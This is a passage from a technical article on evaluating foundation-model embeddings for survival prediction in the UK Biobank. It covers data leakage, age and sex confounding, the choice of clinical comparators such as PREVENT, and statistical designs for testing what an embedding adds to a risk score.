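Lutsker and colleagues may instead have increased λ only when a fit failed, since they call the four values an "escalating penalty sequence". Some fits did fail, and for rheumatoid arthritis the embedding model worked in only one of the five folds. If they did increase λ this way, nothing leaked from the held-out people, but the penalty was chosen for numerical stability, and the embedding might do better with a properly tuned one.

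Nested cross-validation selects the model and measures its performance on different people. *Cancer multi-omics joint dimension reduction leads to reliable and interpretable survival predictions* (2026) uses an inner cross-validation, usually with ten folds, to select the ridge penalty and the number of dimensions by partial likelihood. An outer five-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times, then measures performance on people whose data were not used in that selection. If researchers try several layers or pooling methods, they should choose among them in the inner loop too.

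### Frozen embeddings and fine-tuning

HealthFormer's embeddings were frozen, meaning that the network's weights stayed fixed throughout. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) describes the same approach for language models, where supervision "enters only through the probe", the small model fitted to the embeddings. Researchers can instead fine-tune the network by continuing to train it on the outcome. Fine-tuning can recover information the frozen embedding lost, but it adjusts millions of weights, needs more events, and produces a separate network for each disease.

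Frozen embeddings are most useful when labelled data are scarce. *BCG-FM* (2026) describes a model of the small body movements caused by the heartbeat. A ridge regression on its frozen embedding predicted age with an average error of 3.8 years, compared with 4.4 years for the same network trained from scratch on age. The frozen embedding needed labels from only 500 people to beat the network trained from scratch on 3,372. These results support pretraining, but they don't show whether fine-tuning the pretrained network would have done better.

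For cross-validation, researchers can compute a frozen embedding once for the whole cohort, because no outcome influences it. They must retrain a fine-tuned network in every fold, because it learns from outcomes.

### How outcome information leaks in

Leakage means that a model is fitted or tested using information it would not have when predicting for a new patient. It can occur at several points in the pipeline and usually raises the C-index.

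#### Preparation and tuning on test data

*On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) shows that running steps like PCA on the whole dataset can bias the result substantially in either direction, although researchers often assume these steps are safe because they do not use the outcome. Moscovich and Rosset found the practice in 7 of 20 papers with cross-validated models published in *Science* over 18 months. They also cite a study of gene-expression data in which PCA on the full dataset made the results too optimistic. The remedy is to learn every transformation from the training people alone and then apply it unchanged to the held-out people, as Lutsker and colleagues did with PCA.

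An earlier step in their pipeline did use all 502,244 participants. They ranked each Biobank measurement against the whole cohort to convert it into HealthFormer's tokens. One person hardly affects anyone else's rank in a cohort this large, so the bias should be negligible, though it might not be in a study of 200 patients.

The same person can also appear in both the training and test data. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on tissue images in which this overlap inflated performance by up to 41 percentage points. Keeping all of a person's recordings in one fold prevents it. Leakage can be harder to notice when researchers use outcomes to build features, then save those features and reuse them across folds. *Prompting is not enough* (2026), a study of recorded medical consultations, found that in 3 of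 19 folds the held-out patient's labels had influenced features used to train the final model. Embeddings from a network fine-tuned once on the whole cohort have the same flaw.

#### Disease already present at entry

Someone who had a heart attack five years ago takes different drugs and moves less than before. A model can detect these changes without being able to predict a first heart attack. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own data, which record whether people had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack. A model trained on such data learns to identify people who have already had a heart attack and survived.

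To predict new disease, researchers need to fix an entry date and exclude everyone who already has the condition. For each of 131 disease groups, *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (2026) predicts first diagnoses from 2010 to 2014 among patients with no diagnosis in that group at the start of 2010. Some of these patients may already have had undiagnosed disease, so it is useful to repeat the analysis without events from the first year or two.

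The problem is most severe when an input also defines the outcome. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease partly from blood creatinine. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) reports accuracies of 92.5% to 97.5% without such inputs and 98.75% to 100% with them. Creatinine is a legitimate predictor of kidney disease that develops later, but using it to predict a diagnosis based on the same blood sample is circular.

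#### Measurements made after entry

A health record keeps growing after the date from which a model is supposed to predict, so an embedding of the whole record may include a drug prescribed for the disease being predicted. In an example from *LeakBench* (2026) on predicting deaths in hospital, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.242 with information available at admission and 0.444 with variables that leaked later information. (This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the deaths with fewer false alarms.) Lutsker and colleagues avoided the problem by building the survival embeddings from baseline data only.

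#### Test patients seen in pretraining

A network may have been pretrained on the people later used to test it. How much this matters depends on whether the pretraining used their outcomes. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) describes both cases among models of brain recordings. LaBraM's pretraining probably included the test subjects' signals but never used their labels, whereas BIOT's used the seizure labels of a dataset now used for testing.

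Pretraining on test data without its labels seems to do limited harm. In a controlled experiment with language models, *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (2024) found that pretraining on the test texts gave no systematic advantage over pretraining on other texts. In *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), a model pretrained entirely on one public cancer archive had a larger lead over other models on images from that archive, but it still led when those images were removed.

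Health-record models are more exposed to overlap between pretraining and test data, because many of them learn by predicting the next entry in a record. If the pretraining data include a test patient's later years, the model may already have been trained to predict the diagnosis it is being tested on. HealthFormer avoids this problem because its training data came from a different cohort. For some models, nobody outside the development team can check for overlap. *UltraBench 2* (2026) left three ultrasound models out of its overlap audit because their developers had not listed the training data.

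### Age and sex inside the embedding

Even without leakage, much of an embedding's performance may come from age and sex. HealthFormer's embedding contains both because Lutsker and colleagues added them at every position of the input. Other networks learn them from the raw data. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested five models that had not been trained to recognise sex. A classifier using their embeddings identified sex with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for women and men) of 0.68 to 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

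PCA is unlikely to remove this information, because it keeps the directions in which embeddings vary most, and these can reflect age. *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* found that, in hospital records, patients' embeddings varied most along a direction that tracked age, illness and use of care.

Researchers can check whether an embedding encodes age and sex by trying to predict them from it. They fit a ridge regression for age and a logistic regression for sex on the training people, then test both models on held-out people. They should use the same pooled vector that enters the Cox model, because single tokens understate what it contains. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) adds two controls for brain scans. A small neural network fitted to the same embedding shows whether the linear model missed anything, and a copy of the encoder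 with random weights shows how much could easily be predicted from the scans before the encoder was trained.

A high score proves that age is available in the embedding, but not that the disease model relies on it. To find out how much of the prediction overlaps with age and sex, researchers have to compare models with and without them. Esmaeilpour, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers*, did so for kidney function in 923 people who wore a fitness tracker:

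| Inputs | Share of variation in kidney function explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Wearable embedding | 0.185 |
| Age, sex and BMI | 0.227 |
| Both | 0.283 |

If the two sets of inputs carried separate information, together they would explain about 0.41 of the variance. The embedding adds only 0.056 to what age, sex and BMI explain, so roughly 70% of what it explains on its own overlaps with them. These figures are imprecise because the sample is small, and the overlap is partly due to the formula for estimated kidney function, which includes age and sex. The same effect appears in a simpler measurement from the study. People with more deep sleep had better kidney function (correlation 0.21), but no sleep measure was significantly associated with it after adjustment for age and sex.

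## Which comparator an embedding has to beat

The wearable embedding explained a fair share of the variation in kidney function on its own, but added much less once age, sex and BMI were in the model. Its apparent value depended on the comparator, and researchers choose comparators of very different strength. The table lists five, roughly from easiest to hardest to beat.

| Comparator | How researchers build it | What a higher C-index for the embedding shows |
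|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and BMI | Fit a Cox model on these three variables | The raw data contain some information about risk beyond basic demographics |
| Published score | Apply the published equation unchanged | The embedding ranks this cohort better than the equation doctors use, though only the embedding's coefficients come from this cohort |
| Refitted score | Re-estimate the score's coefficients on the study's data | The embedding predicts better than the best weighted sum of the score's inputs |
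| All raw variables | Fit a Cox model on every measurement the network received | The network found patterns that a weighted sum of its inputs misses |
| End-to-end model | Train a flexible model directly on the raw data and the outcome | Pretraining helped |

Age, sex and BMI are easy to beat because almost any blood test or scan contains information about health that these three variables leave out. For lung disease, asking about smoking would probably be enough to beat them.

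The order is not strict. A Cox model on age, sex and BMI is fitted to the outcome and cohort under study, so it can rank people better than a published score that has more inputs but comes from another population or predicts a different disease.

Comparing the embedding with the raw variables comes closest to isolating what the network contributes. When the input is a set of blood tests and body measurements, the comparator is a Cox model fitted directly to them. A sleep recording or a scan has no short list of raw variables, so the nearest equivalent is a model fitted to the measurements that specialists already extract, such as the number of breathing pauses per hour.

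An end-to-end model can also use nonlinear effects and interactions. It might be boosted decision trees for tables of measurements, or the embedding's own network trained from random weights for recordings. If it predicts better than the embedding, pretraining has probably lost information relevant to that disease. This comparison matters more to developers deciding whether to pretrain than to a clinic choosing between finished tools.

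### HealthFormer against demographics and raw measurements

HealthFormer's results change a great deal with the comparator. For each of the 30 UK Biobank outcomes, Lutsker and colleagues report the C-index of four models. Three are Cox models, one on age, sex and BMI, one on the raw Biobank measurements and one on the embedding. The fourth combines the last two by averaging their rankings. The main text discusses the gain over age, sex and BMI, while the results for the raw measurements appear only in the supplement. Eight of the outcomes give an idea of the range:

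| Outcome | Age, sex and BMI | Raw measurements | Embedding | Embedding and raw measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 0.685 | 0.824 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.744 | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.841 |
| Cardiovascular death | 0.760 | 0.805 | 0.826 | 0.828 |
| Heart failure | 0.761 | 0.798 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Ischaemic stroke | 0.716 | 0.746 | 0.743 | 0.752 |
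| Hypertension | 0.682 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.760 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.763 | 0.770 | 0.752 | 0.772 |
| Crohn's disease | 0.536 | 0.675 | 0.620 | 0.663 |

The next table summarises all 30. Its medians and the counts in its two middle rows come from subtracting the C-indices in the supplementary table for each outcome. The paper does not report these medians and counts.

| Comparison | Outcomes with a higher C-index | Median ΔC |
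|---|---|---|
| Embedding against age, sex and BMI | 27 of 30 | +0.031 |
| Raw measurements against age, sex and BMI | 30 of 30 | +0.034 |
| Embedding against raw measurements | 13 of 30 | about 0 |
| Embedding and raw measurements against raw measurements alone | 27 of 30 | +0.007 |

For a typical outcome, a Cox model on the raw measurements improved on age, sex and BMI as much as the embedding did. The largest gain in the paper, 0.14 in C-index, was for COPD, a lung disease caused mainly by smoking. But the raw measurements include smoking, and the Cox model on them reached the same C-index. The gain over demographics therefore shows only that the Biobank's measurements predict disease, which was already known.

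The embedding and the raw measurements scored within 0.01 of each other for 16 outcomes. The embedding scored more than 0.01 higher for four others: death from any cause, from cancer, from cardiovascular disease and from neurodegenerative disease. These four results are the best evidence that the network extracted something a weighted sum of the measurements does not contain. For death from any cause, the embedding alone did slightly better than the combination (0.785 against 0.783).

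The raw measurements outperformed the embedding by more than 0.01 for the other ten outcomes, including Crohn's disease, multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease and rheumatoid arthritis. Many of these conditions are uncommon, and a model with 512 inputs can easily overfit when there are few events. The figure for rheumatoid arthritis comes from the only fold in which the embedding model worked, but leaving that figure out changes none of the medians by more than 0.002.

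The two models may have received different information. HealthFormer received the 74 kinds of Biobank measurement that matched its training data. The Cox model received every numeric variable with less than 20% of its values missing, including lifestyle and medication variables. Some of these may not have been among HealthFormer's inputs, which would bias the comparison against the embedding. The comparison could also favor the embedding if HealthFormer received measurements that the Cox model excluded because too many participants lacked them. A Cox model restricted to HealthFormer's inputs would remove this doubt.

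Even a clear gain over that model would not show that pretraining was responsible. A Cox model of this kind gives each variable a single coefficient, so it misses effects such as a risk that rises at both very low and very high body weight. Boosted trees on the same variables might capture those effects without pretraining. Lutsker and colleagues did not compare against an end-to-end model for these outcomes.

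HealthFormer's improvement in forecasting people's own measurements two years later also depends on the comparator. It raised the correlation between forecast and result by an average of 0.0235 over repeating each person's first value, but by only 0.001 over a linear regression on the first value, age, sex and BMI. The main text reports that HealthFormer did better for 51 of the 57 measurements with a significant difference. That count is accurate, but it excludes the measurements for which the two methods did not differ significantly.

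In NHANES, a US health survey, Lutsker and colleagues used an even weaker comparator, age and sex alone. The embedding had a higher AUC for seven of eight conditions that people already had, with the largest gain, about 0.08, for diabetes. Doctors diagnose diabetes from blood sugar, which is one of the measurements HealthFormer was trained on, so a single glucose test would have been a more informative comparator.

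### An implausibly low result for PREVENT

The embedding's 11 wins over clinical scores need a closer look. The largest difference in C-index that Lutsker and colleagues quote is 0.17, over PREVENT-ASCVD for ischaemic stroke (stroke caused by a blocked artery). They do not give PREVENT's C-index in a table, but the embedding's was 0.743, so PREVENT's must have been about 0.57.

Age, sex and BMI alone reached 0.716 for the same outcome. PREVENT also includes age and sex, along with blood pressure, smoking and other known causes of stroke. Its published coefficients may be slightly wrong for British volunteers, but they would have to be very wrong to cancel most of the information in age.

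Other researchers have tested PREVENT in the UK Biobank and found nothing of the kind. Ambrosio, Alebna and colleagues (2025) studied 368,125 participants. Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026) compared PREVENT, SCORE2 and QRISK3 in 302,670 participants who had complete data for all three. They used the PREVENT equation for total cardiovascular disease and tried it on each score's definition of the outcome:

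| Study | Score | Outcome | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambrosio and colleagues | PREVENT | ASCVD | 0.728 | 0.687 |
| Ambrosio and colleagues | Pooled cohort equations | ASCVD | 0.729 | 0.688 |
| Kastrati and colleagues | PREVENT | PREVENT's own | 0.743 | 0.687 |
| Kastrati and colleagues | PREVENT | SCORE2's | 0.737 | 0.683 |
| Kastrati and colleagues | PREVENT | QRISK3's | 0.714 | 0.682 |

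The figures from Ambrosio and colleagues are Harrell's C, and those from Kastrati and colleagues are ten-year AUCs. *Combined clinical, metabolomic, and polygenic scores for cardiovascular risk prediction* reports similar discrimination for SCORE2, with a C-index of 0.719, calculated within each sex, among 297,463 Biobank participants.

None of these studies examined ischaemic stroke alone, which may be harder to predict than heart attack and stroke together. But scores designed for stroke predict it reasonably well, with average C-indices of 0.714 and 0.709 for two of them in Nadarajah's meta-analysis, *Prediction models for incident stroke in the community*. PREVENT might do somewhat worse than a dedicated score, but 0.57 is far below all of these values.

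The paper does not give enough detail to identify the cause. Its list of PREVENT's inputs omits blood pressure treatment and statin use. Both are in the published equation, but leaving them out would be unlikely to have such a large effect on its own. The units could be wrong, since the Biobank records cholesterol in mmol/L and creatinine in µmol/L, while American calculators usually take mg/dL. Other possible causes are missing values, a reversed code for sex or smoking, or an error in reporting the difference. The paper is also inconsistent about which score it used for cardiovascular death, naming PREVENT in the methods and SCORE2 in a figure caption.

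Another possibility is a mistake in combining PREVENT's separate equations for women and men. Take a cohort that is half women, in which the score has a C-index of 0.70 within each sex and men have 55% of the strokes. Suppose an error in the code places every woman above every man. The score is then right in 70% of same-sex pairs, but in a mixed pair it is right only when the woman had the stroke, which is 45% of the time:

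C = 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.575

In this example, one misplaced constant is enough to turn an ordinary score into one that barely beats chance, without affecting the embedding model. The example does not show that Lutsker and colleagues made such an error.

If PREVENT had ranked people as well as age, sex and BMI did, the embedding's advantage for ischaemic stroke would have been 0.03 instead of 0.17. Researchers can catch an underperforming score by checking it against age and sex in their own data, and against earlier validations in the same cohort, before comparing it with anything new.

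### Published and refitted scores

Lutsker and colleagues calculated the clinical scores "directly from participant data without Cox fitting", but they fitted the embedding's coefficients on Biobank participants. This gives the embedding an advantage even with cross-validation, because the training and test participants come from the same cohort, with the same recruitment, treatment habits and diagnostic codes.

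Researchers can reduce this advantage by adapting the score to the new data, which they can do to two different degrees. If η is the score's published linear predictor, the options are

published: η = β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

recalibrated: η′ = a + bη

refitted: η″ = β₁′x₁ + … + βₚ′xₚ

Recalibration estimates only a and b from the new data, which corrects the predicted risks but leaves the C-index unchanged as long as b is positive. Recalibrating women and men separately, however, can change how women rank relative to men. Refitting re-estimates every coefficient, so it can change the ranking, for example by giving blood pressure more weight relative to age.

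Differences between populations often affect a score's predicted risks far more than its ranking of patients. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* tested two American scores, the pooled cohort equations and PREVENT, and one developed in China, China-PAR, on 79,497 Chinese adults. In men, the pooled cohort equations overestimated the ten-year risk of ASCVD by 35% and PREVENT underestimated it by 29%. Yet the three scores ranked people about equally well. In men, the C-index was 0.675 for the pooled cohort equations and 0.685 for both PREVENT and China-PAR. In women, all three scores had C-indices between 0.735 and 0.738.

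Changing the inputs doesn't seem to matter much either. *Discrimination and calibration performances of non-laboratory-based and laboratory-based cardiovascular risk predictions*, a systematic review, found a median C-index difference of 0.01 between equations with and without blood tests. In *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, a study of 193,885 American adults, PREVENT had a C-index of 0.723, compared with 0.725 for the pooled cohort equations. General cardiovascular scores therefore tend to rank people about equally well, probably because they all use age, smoking and blood pressure.

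These results suggest that refitting a good score for its intended outcome would raise its C-index by about 0.01, although none of these comparisons measures the effect of refitting directly. That is small next to a claimed gain of 0.17, but larger than the median gain of 0.007 from adding HealthFormer's embedding to the raw measurements. Refitting could help much more for an outcome the score was not built to predict, because the published weights were meant for a different disease.

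Whether to compare an embedding with the published PREVENT equation or a refitted version depends on the claim. If a clinic already uses PREVENT and is deciding whether to replace it, the published equation is the right comparator, ideally in patients from outside the cohort used to fit the embedding's coefficients. A claim that the embedding contains more information than the usual risk factors requires the refitted version. PREVENT has few enough inputs that a paper with a large cohort can report both comparisons with almost no extra work.

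### Scores applied to the wrong outcome

Lutsker and colleagues used the Framingham cardiovascular score as the comparator for hypertension and reported a gain of 0.06. That puts Framingham at about 0.69, only slightly above the 0.682 for age, sex and BMI. The Framingham score includes high blood pressure as an input, and its coefficients reflect how strongly each input is related to cardiovascular events.

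The Framingham score's weights are suited to heart disease, but a future diagnosis of hypertension depends on different things. Someone with a systolic pressure of 138 mm Hg is far more likely to be diagnosed soon than someone at 115, because 138 is already close to the diagnostic threshold. Smoking and HDL cholesterol are much weaker predictors of who will cross it. The weights in the embedding's Cox model, however, were fitted to hypertension. A fairer comparator would be a score built for new hypertension or the Framingham inputs refitted to this outcome. The Cox model on raw measurements is close to the second option, and it matched the embedding at 0.755.

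Several other comparators also match their outcomes poorly. For chronic kidney disease, the comparator was estimated kidney filtration rate, a single laboratory result that doctors use to diagnose the disease. For osteoporosis, it was a version of FRAX, a fracture prediction tool, simplified to use age, sex, BMI and heel bone density. For angina, it was PREVENT, whose outcome does not include angina. CHARGE-AF for atrial fibrillation and PREVENT's heart failure equation for heart failure do match their outcomes.

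A mismatch in outcome definitions does not always make a score worse at ranking patients by risk. In the comparison by Kastrati and colleagues, using a different definition of cardiovascular disease changed PREVENT's AUC by 0.004 in men and 0.03 in women. In women, QRISK3 had a higher AUC for PREVENT's outcome (0.747) than for its own (0.724). However, the three definitions overlap heavily, since all include heart attack and stroke. Their event rates differ more. Within ten years, 1.9% of women had an event under PREVENT's definition and 4.2% under QRISK3's, so the same predicted risk cannot be well calibrated for both.

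A narrower outcome can make a score appear to discriminate better. Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, found excellent discrimination for fatal events in a sample representative of the US population. Kastrati and colleagues cite C-indices of 0.873 in men and 0.904 in women from a validation of PREVENT that counted only deaths. Both are far above PREVENT's results in the Biobank.

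### CE-Agent and the calculators' own outcomes

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction*. Their model, CE-Agent, predicts cardiovascular disease and lung cancer using a regression on clinical risk factors and chest CT measurements, rather than an embedding. Before looking at outcomes, they used published studies to set limits on the weights of established risk factors. They then fitted the model to the cohort, choosing the best weights within those limits and estimating the baseline risk and the weights of new CT measurements.

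They tested CE-Agent in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), a US cohort in which blood pressure, cholesterol and kidney function had all been measured, and held back 1,974 people for the test. They then judged two established calculators on the outcomes those calculators were designed to predict:

| Outcome | Calculator's AUC | CE-Agent's AUC | Calculator's predicted events per observed event | CE-Agent's predicted events per observed event |
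|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ASCVD (pooled cohort equations) | 0.777 | 0.802 | 1.70 | 1.04 |
| Broad cardiovascular disease (Framingham) | 0.789 | 0.813 | 1.44 | 0.97 |

The AUCs are time-dependent and averaged over follow-up. Both gains are about 0.025, which is believable for a model that can also use CT scans. But the calculators used their published coefficients, while CE-Agent learned some of its weights from MESA, so the gains reflect both new information and local fitting. Recalibrating the calculators could probably have produced most of the improvement in calibration.

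When Lai and colleagues used cardiovascular death as the outcome in the same cohort, CE-Agent only matched the calculators, even though they were not designed to predict death alone. But it outperformed the other survival and machine-learning models fitted on the same 22 predictors and matched a Cox model with 58 predictors.

The researchers' other cohort was the National Lung Screening Trial, with 53,452 people who had smoked heavily. The trial had not measured blood pressure, cholesterol or kidney function, so Lai and colleagues gave every participant the same reference values when calculating Framingham, the pooled cohort equations and PREVENT, which meant these inputs could not help rank participants. CE-Agent outperformed all three scores with a C-index of 0.731, but the scores lacked real values for some of their most important inputs. CE-Agent did no better than survival and machine-learning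 models trained on data from all 33 hospitals.

The lung trial also shows how refitting can produce a weaker comparator. Models fitted at a single hospital without limits on their weights had an average AUC of 0.656 for cardiovascular death at the other 32 hospitals. With limits taken from published research, the average rose to 0.725. Small cohorts contain few events, and treatment can distort the associations between risk factors and outcomes. In MESA, for example, doctors had given statins to people at high risk, so lower cholesterol could appear to go with higher risk. A researcher who refits PREVENT on a few dozen events may therefore get a worse model than the published equation, and one that is easier for an embedding to beat.

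Lai and colleagues compared CE-Agent with the published and recalibrated versions of PLCOm2012, an established score for choosing whom to screen for lung cancer. The published version predicted 14% fewer cancers than occurred over six years, while CE-Agent's prediction was within 1%. For ranking people by risk, CE-Agent had an AUC of 0.708 and the recalibrated score had one of 0.704, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

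## Testing what an embedding adds to a risk score

Most comparisons so far have been head-to-head. One model predicts from the embedding, another predicts from the risk score, and the model with the higher C-index is judged better. This result is a poor guide to how well the embedding and the score would predict together, which is what a clinic that keeps using its risk score needs to know.

### Overlap between the embedding and the score

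The gain from combining two predictors depends on how much they overlap. It is easy to calculate if both follow a normal distribution with the same spread in people who have the event and people who don't. Let d be the gap between the averages of these two groups, in standard deviations. A single predictor then has AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the best weighted sum of two predictors,

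d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between them among people with the same outcome. Suppose the score has an AUC of 0.75 (d₁ = 0.95) and the embedding model only 0.68 (d₂ = 0.66):

| Correlation ρ | AUC of the best weighted sum | AUC of a simple average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.794 | 0.790 |
| 0.3 | 0.767 | 0.761 |
| 0.5 | 0.755 | 0.745 |
| 0.69 | 0.750 | 0.733 |

On its own, the embedding performs worse than the score by the same margin in every row. Adding it to the score raises the AUC by 0.044 when the two are unrelated but does not raise it when their correlation is 0.69.

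An embedding model that outperforms a published risk score has not necessarily shown added value either. Its lead may come only from coefficients that suit the study's participants better, in which case it disappears once researchers refit the score. Boulesteix and Sauerbrei (2010), in *Added predictive value of high-throughput molecular data to clinical data*, do accept that a molecular model has shown added value if it performs substantially better than the clinical model, though they expect this to be rare.

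In *A latent ODE approach to full-cycle biventricular cardiac motion modeling*, refitting a heart failure score raised its C-index from 0.685 to 0.704 without any new predictors. An embedding that only reproduced the refitted weights would therefore have beaten the published score by 0.019 without adding any information beyond the score's inputs.

### Four ways to combine them

Let x₁ to xₚ be the clinical score's inputs, s its published linear predictor, and z₁ to z_q the embedding's entries. Let r be a single risk score from a model fitted to the embedding alone.

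| Design | Prediction | What researchers estimate when combining |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + γ₁z₁ + … + γ_q z_q | The weights of all inputs and all embedding entries |
| Offset | s + γ₁z₁ + … + γ_q z_q | The weights of the embedding entries |
| Stacked | βs + γr | Two weights |
| Rank-averaged | [rank(s) + rank(r)] / 2 | Nothing |

Each model is compared with the same model without the embedding. Strictly speaking, all the comparisons except the rank average are nested, because the larger model contains every predictor in the smaller one. In the table, however, "nested" refers only to the version that re-estimates each input's weight.

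Much of the thinking about these designs comes from cancer research, where the new predictors are the activity levels of thousands of genes. By 2010, researchers had published hundreds of gene signatures, but many failed when others tested them on new patients. The statistical problem is the same as with an embedding, because both add a great many new predictors to a few well-understood clinical ones.

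#### Nested models

A nested comparison is the hardest test for the embedding, because the score's inputs get new weights too. Any gain has to come from something that a weighted sum of those inputs can't supply.

The embedding's many entries make a penalty necessary, and a penalty that treats all predictors alike shrinks age as readily as the 317th entry of the embedding. The solution is to penalise only the embedding:

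ℓ(β, γ) − (λ/2)(γ₁² + … + γ_q²)

In *Investigating the prediction ability of survival models*, De Bin, Sauerbrei and Boulesteix (2014) predicted metastasis or death in breast cancer from six clinical predictors and gene activity. They fitted their models on 283 patients (58 events) and validated them on another 182 (41 events). A lasso that penalised all the variables equally kept 46 gene measurements and none of the clinical predictors. When they penalised only the genes, the lasso kept all six clinical predictors and no genes, and it predicted better in the validation patients.

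Equal penalties can also hide a real contribution from the new data. As Boulesteix and Sauerbrei explain, a combined model that has lost good clinical predictors will perform worse than it should, so the genes appear to add little.

#### The score as a fixed offset

An offset is a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1. Entering the published score as an offset keeps its weights unchanged, so the embedding can only correct the score's errors. This suits a clinic that plans to keep its score and add a correction to it.

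But the corrections may not involve new information. If the score underweights age in this cohort, an embedding that encodes age can correct for this. The offset design therefore tends to make an embedding's added value look larger than the nested design does. It can also reduce accuracy somewhat, because the best weight for a clinical predictor may change when a correlated predictor is added.

#### One embedding score, then a small model

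Stacking condenses the embedding into a single number before combining it with the clinical score. The final model has only two coefficients, which makes it easy to interpret and stable even when there are few events.

But r comes from a model fitted without s. Its weights are chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible, and in most cohorts much of that predictive power comes from age, which the clinical score already contains. A weaker signal that the score lacks may get little weight, so stacking can understate what the embedding could add. A joint fit, or one with s as an offset, instead adjusts the embedding's weights to predict the risk that the score leaves unexplained.

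#### Averaging ranks

To average ranks, researchers order everyone by the risk score, order them again by the embedding model's predictions, and take the mean of each person's two positions. This step can't overfit because it has no weight to estimate. HealthFormer's combined model uses this method.

The drawback is that both predictors count equally, however good they are. The simple average in the table of AUCs above behaves much like an average of ranks. Its AUC falls below the score's own 0.75 once the correlation reaches 0.5, although the best weighted sum still improves on it. A rank average that fails to beat the score is therefore weak evidence that the embedding adds nothing. A rank average also gives no absolute risk, so a doctor could not compare it with a treatment threshold.

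In every design, a poor clinical model leaves more for the new data to explain. Volkmann, De Bin and colleagues (2019), in *A plea for taking all available clinical information into account*, complain that research on combining the two kinds of data has often neglected the clinical side. De Bin and colleagues note that in their second example, the childhood cancer neuroblastoma, the clinical model included only age and a risk group, which left more for the genes to explain.

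### Why the embedding score must come from other people

Stacking gives badly misleading results when researchers fit r and then add it to s in the same people. Even a score fitted to random noise can predict outcomes almost perfectly in the people used to fit it, so a Cox model that combines it with s in those people will give it a large weight and appear to predict far better than s alone.

In new people, the same weight makes predictions worse. Under the normal model above, giving pure noise as much weight as the risk score lowers the AUC from 0.75 to 0.68. Similarly, in the breast cancer data, De Bin and colleagues condensed the genes into one score with the lasso or with boosting (which builds a model in many small steps) and added it to the clinical predictors. The combined model predicted worse in the validation patients than the clinical model alone. They attribute this to overfitting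 and to the overlap between the clinical predictors and a gene score built without them.

Out-of-fold predictions largely avoid this. Cross-validation gives each person a value of r from a model that was not trained on their data, so we can fit a single Cox model on s and r to the whole cohort. Statisticians call this approach pre-validation.

This does not fully solve the problem, because each person's r depends on the outcomes of people in the other folds. The observations are therefore no longer independent, and the usual p-value for γ is unreliable. Boulesteix and Sauerbrei point to a permutation version of the test as a remedy. The C-index of the combined model should also be computed on separate held-out people, since β and γ have been fitted too.

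Using a separate validation cohort is simpler. Researchers fix r in the first cohort, calculate it for everyone in the second, and cross-validate two models there, one with r and one without. This fits the clinical weights in both models to the second cohort. The embedding's weights still come from the first, which can put the embedding at a slight disadvantage.

Sometimes the combined model has to be both fitted and tested in the validation data. De Bin, Herold and Boulesteix (2014), in *Added predictive value of omics data*, examined an eight-gene signature for survival in chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. Its developers measured the genes with microarrays in the 151 training patients but with a different laboratory technique in the validation patients, of whom 131 had complete data. The two sets of values were not comparable, so a combined model fitted in the first group could not be applied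 to the second. The paper recommends repeated cross-validation within the validation data.

### The likelihood-ratio test

For nested models there is a standard test of whether the extra predictors carry any information. It compares the maximised log partial likelihoods of the two models, fitted to the same people without a penalty:

LR = 2 × (ℓ_larger − ℓ_smaller)

If the extra predictors are useless, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each added coefficient. With a single added score, LR would then exceed 3.84 in about 5% of studies.

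The likelihood-ratio test usually detects a small contribution more easily than a test of ΔC, because the likelihood also rises when a model widens the gap in predicted risk between two people who were already in the right order. The C-index changes only when two people swap places in the ranking.

For example, suppose the normal model holds and a study has 500 events and a very large number of people without one. The score has an AUC of 0.75. The new predictor is unrelated to the score and has an AUC of 0.54 by itself. The best combination of the two raises the AUC by 0.0024, with a standard error of about 0.0017 (p = 0.17), but the new predictor's coefficient would be about 3.2 standard errors from zero (p about 0.002). A researcher who tested only the change in AUC would probably miss a real effect.

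The more sensitive test requires an added score developed on different patients, because otherwise overfitting will look like added predictive value. The chi-squared distribution also doesn't apply when the model adds hundreds of penalised coefficients. Other tests cover that case. One shuffles the molecular data among patients while leaving the clinical predictors in place, and checks how often the shuffled data fit as well as the real data.

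When the risk score s is included as an offset, an embedding can pass the test just by correcting the scale of s. If s exaggerates the differences in risk between people, an embedding that correlates with s will improve the likelihood by shrinking those differences, even though it has no new information and barely changes the ranking. Estimating a coefficient for s removes this problem.

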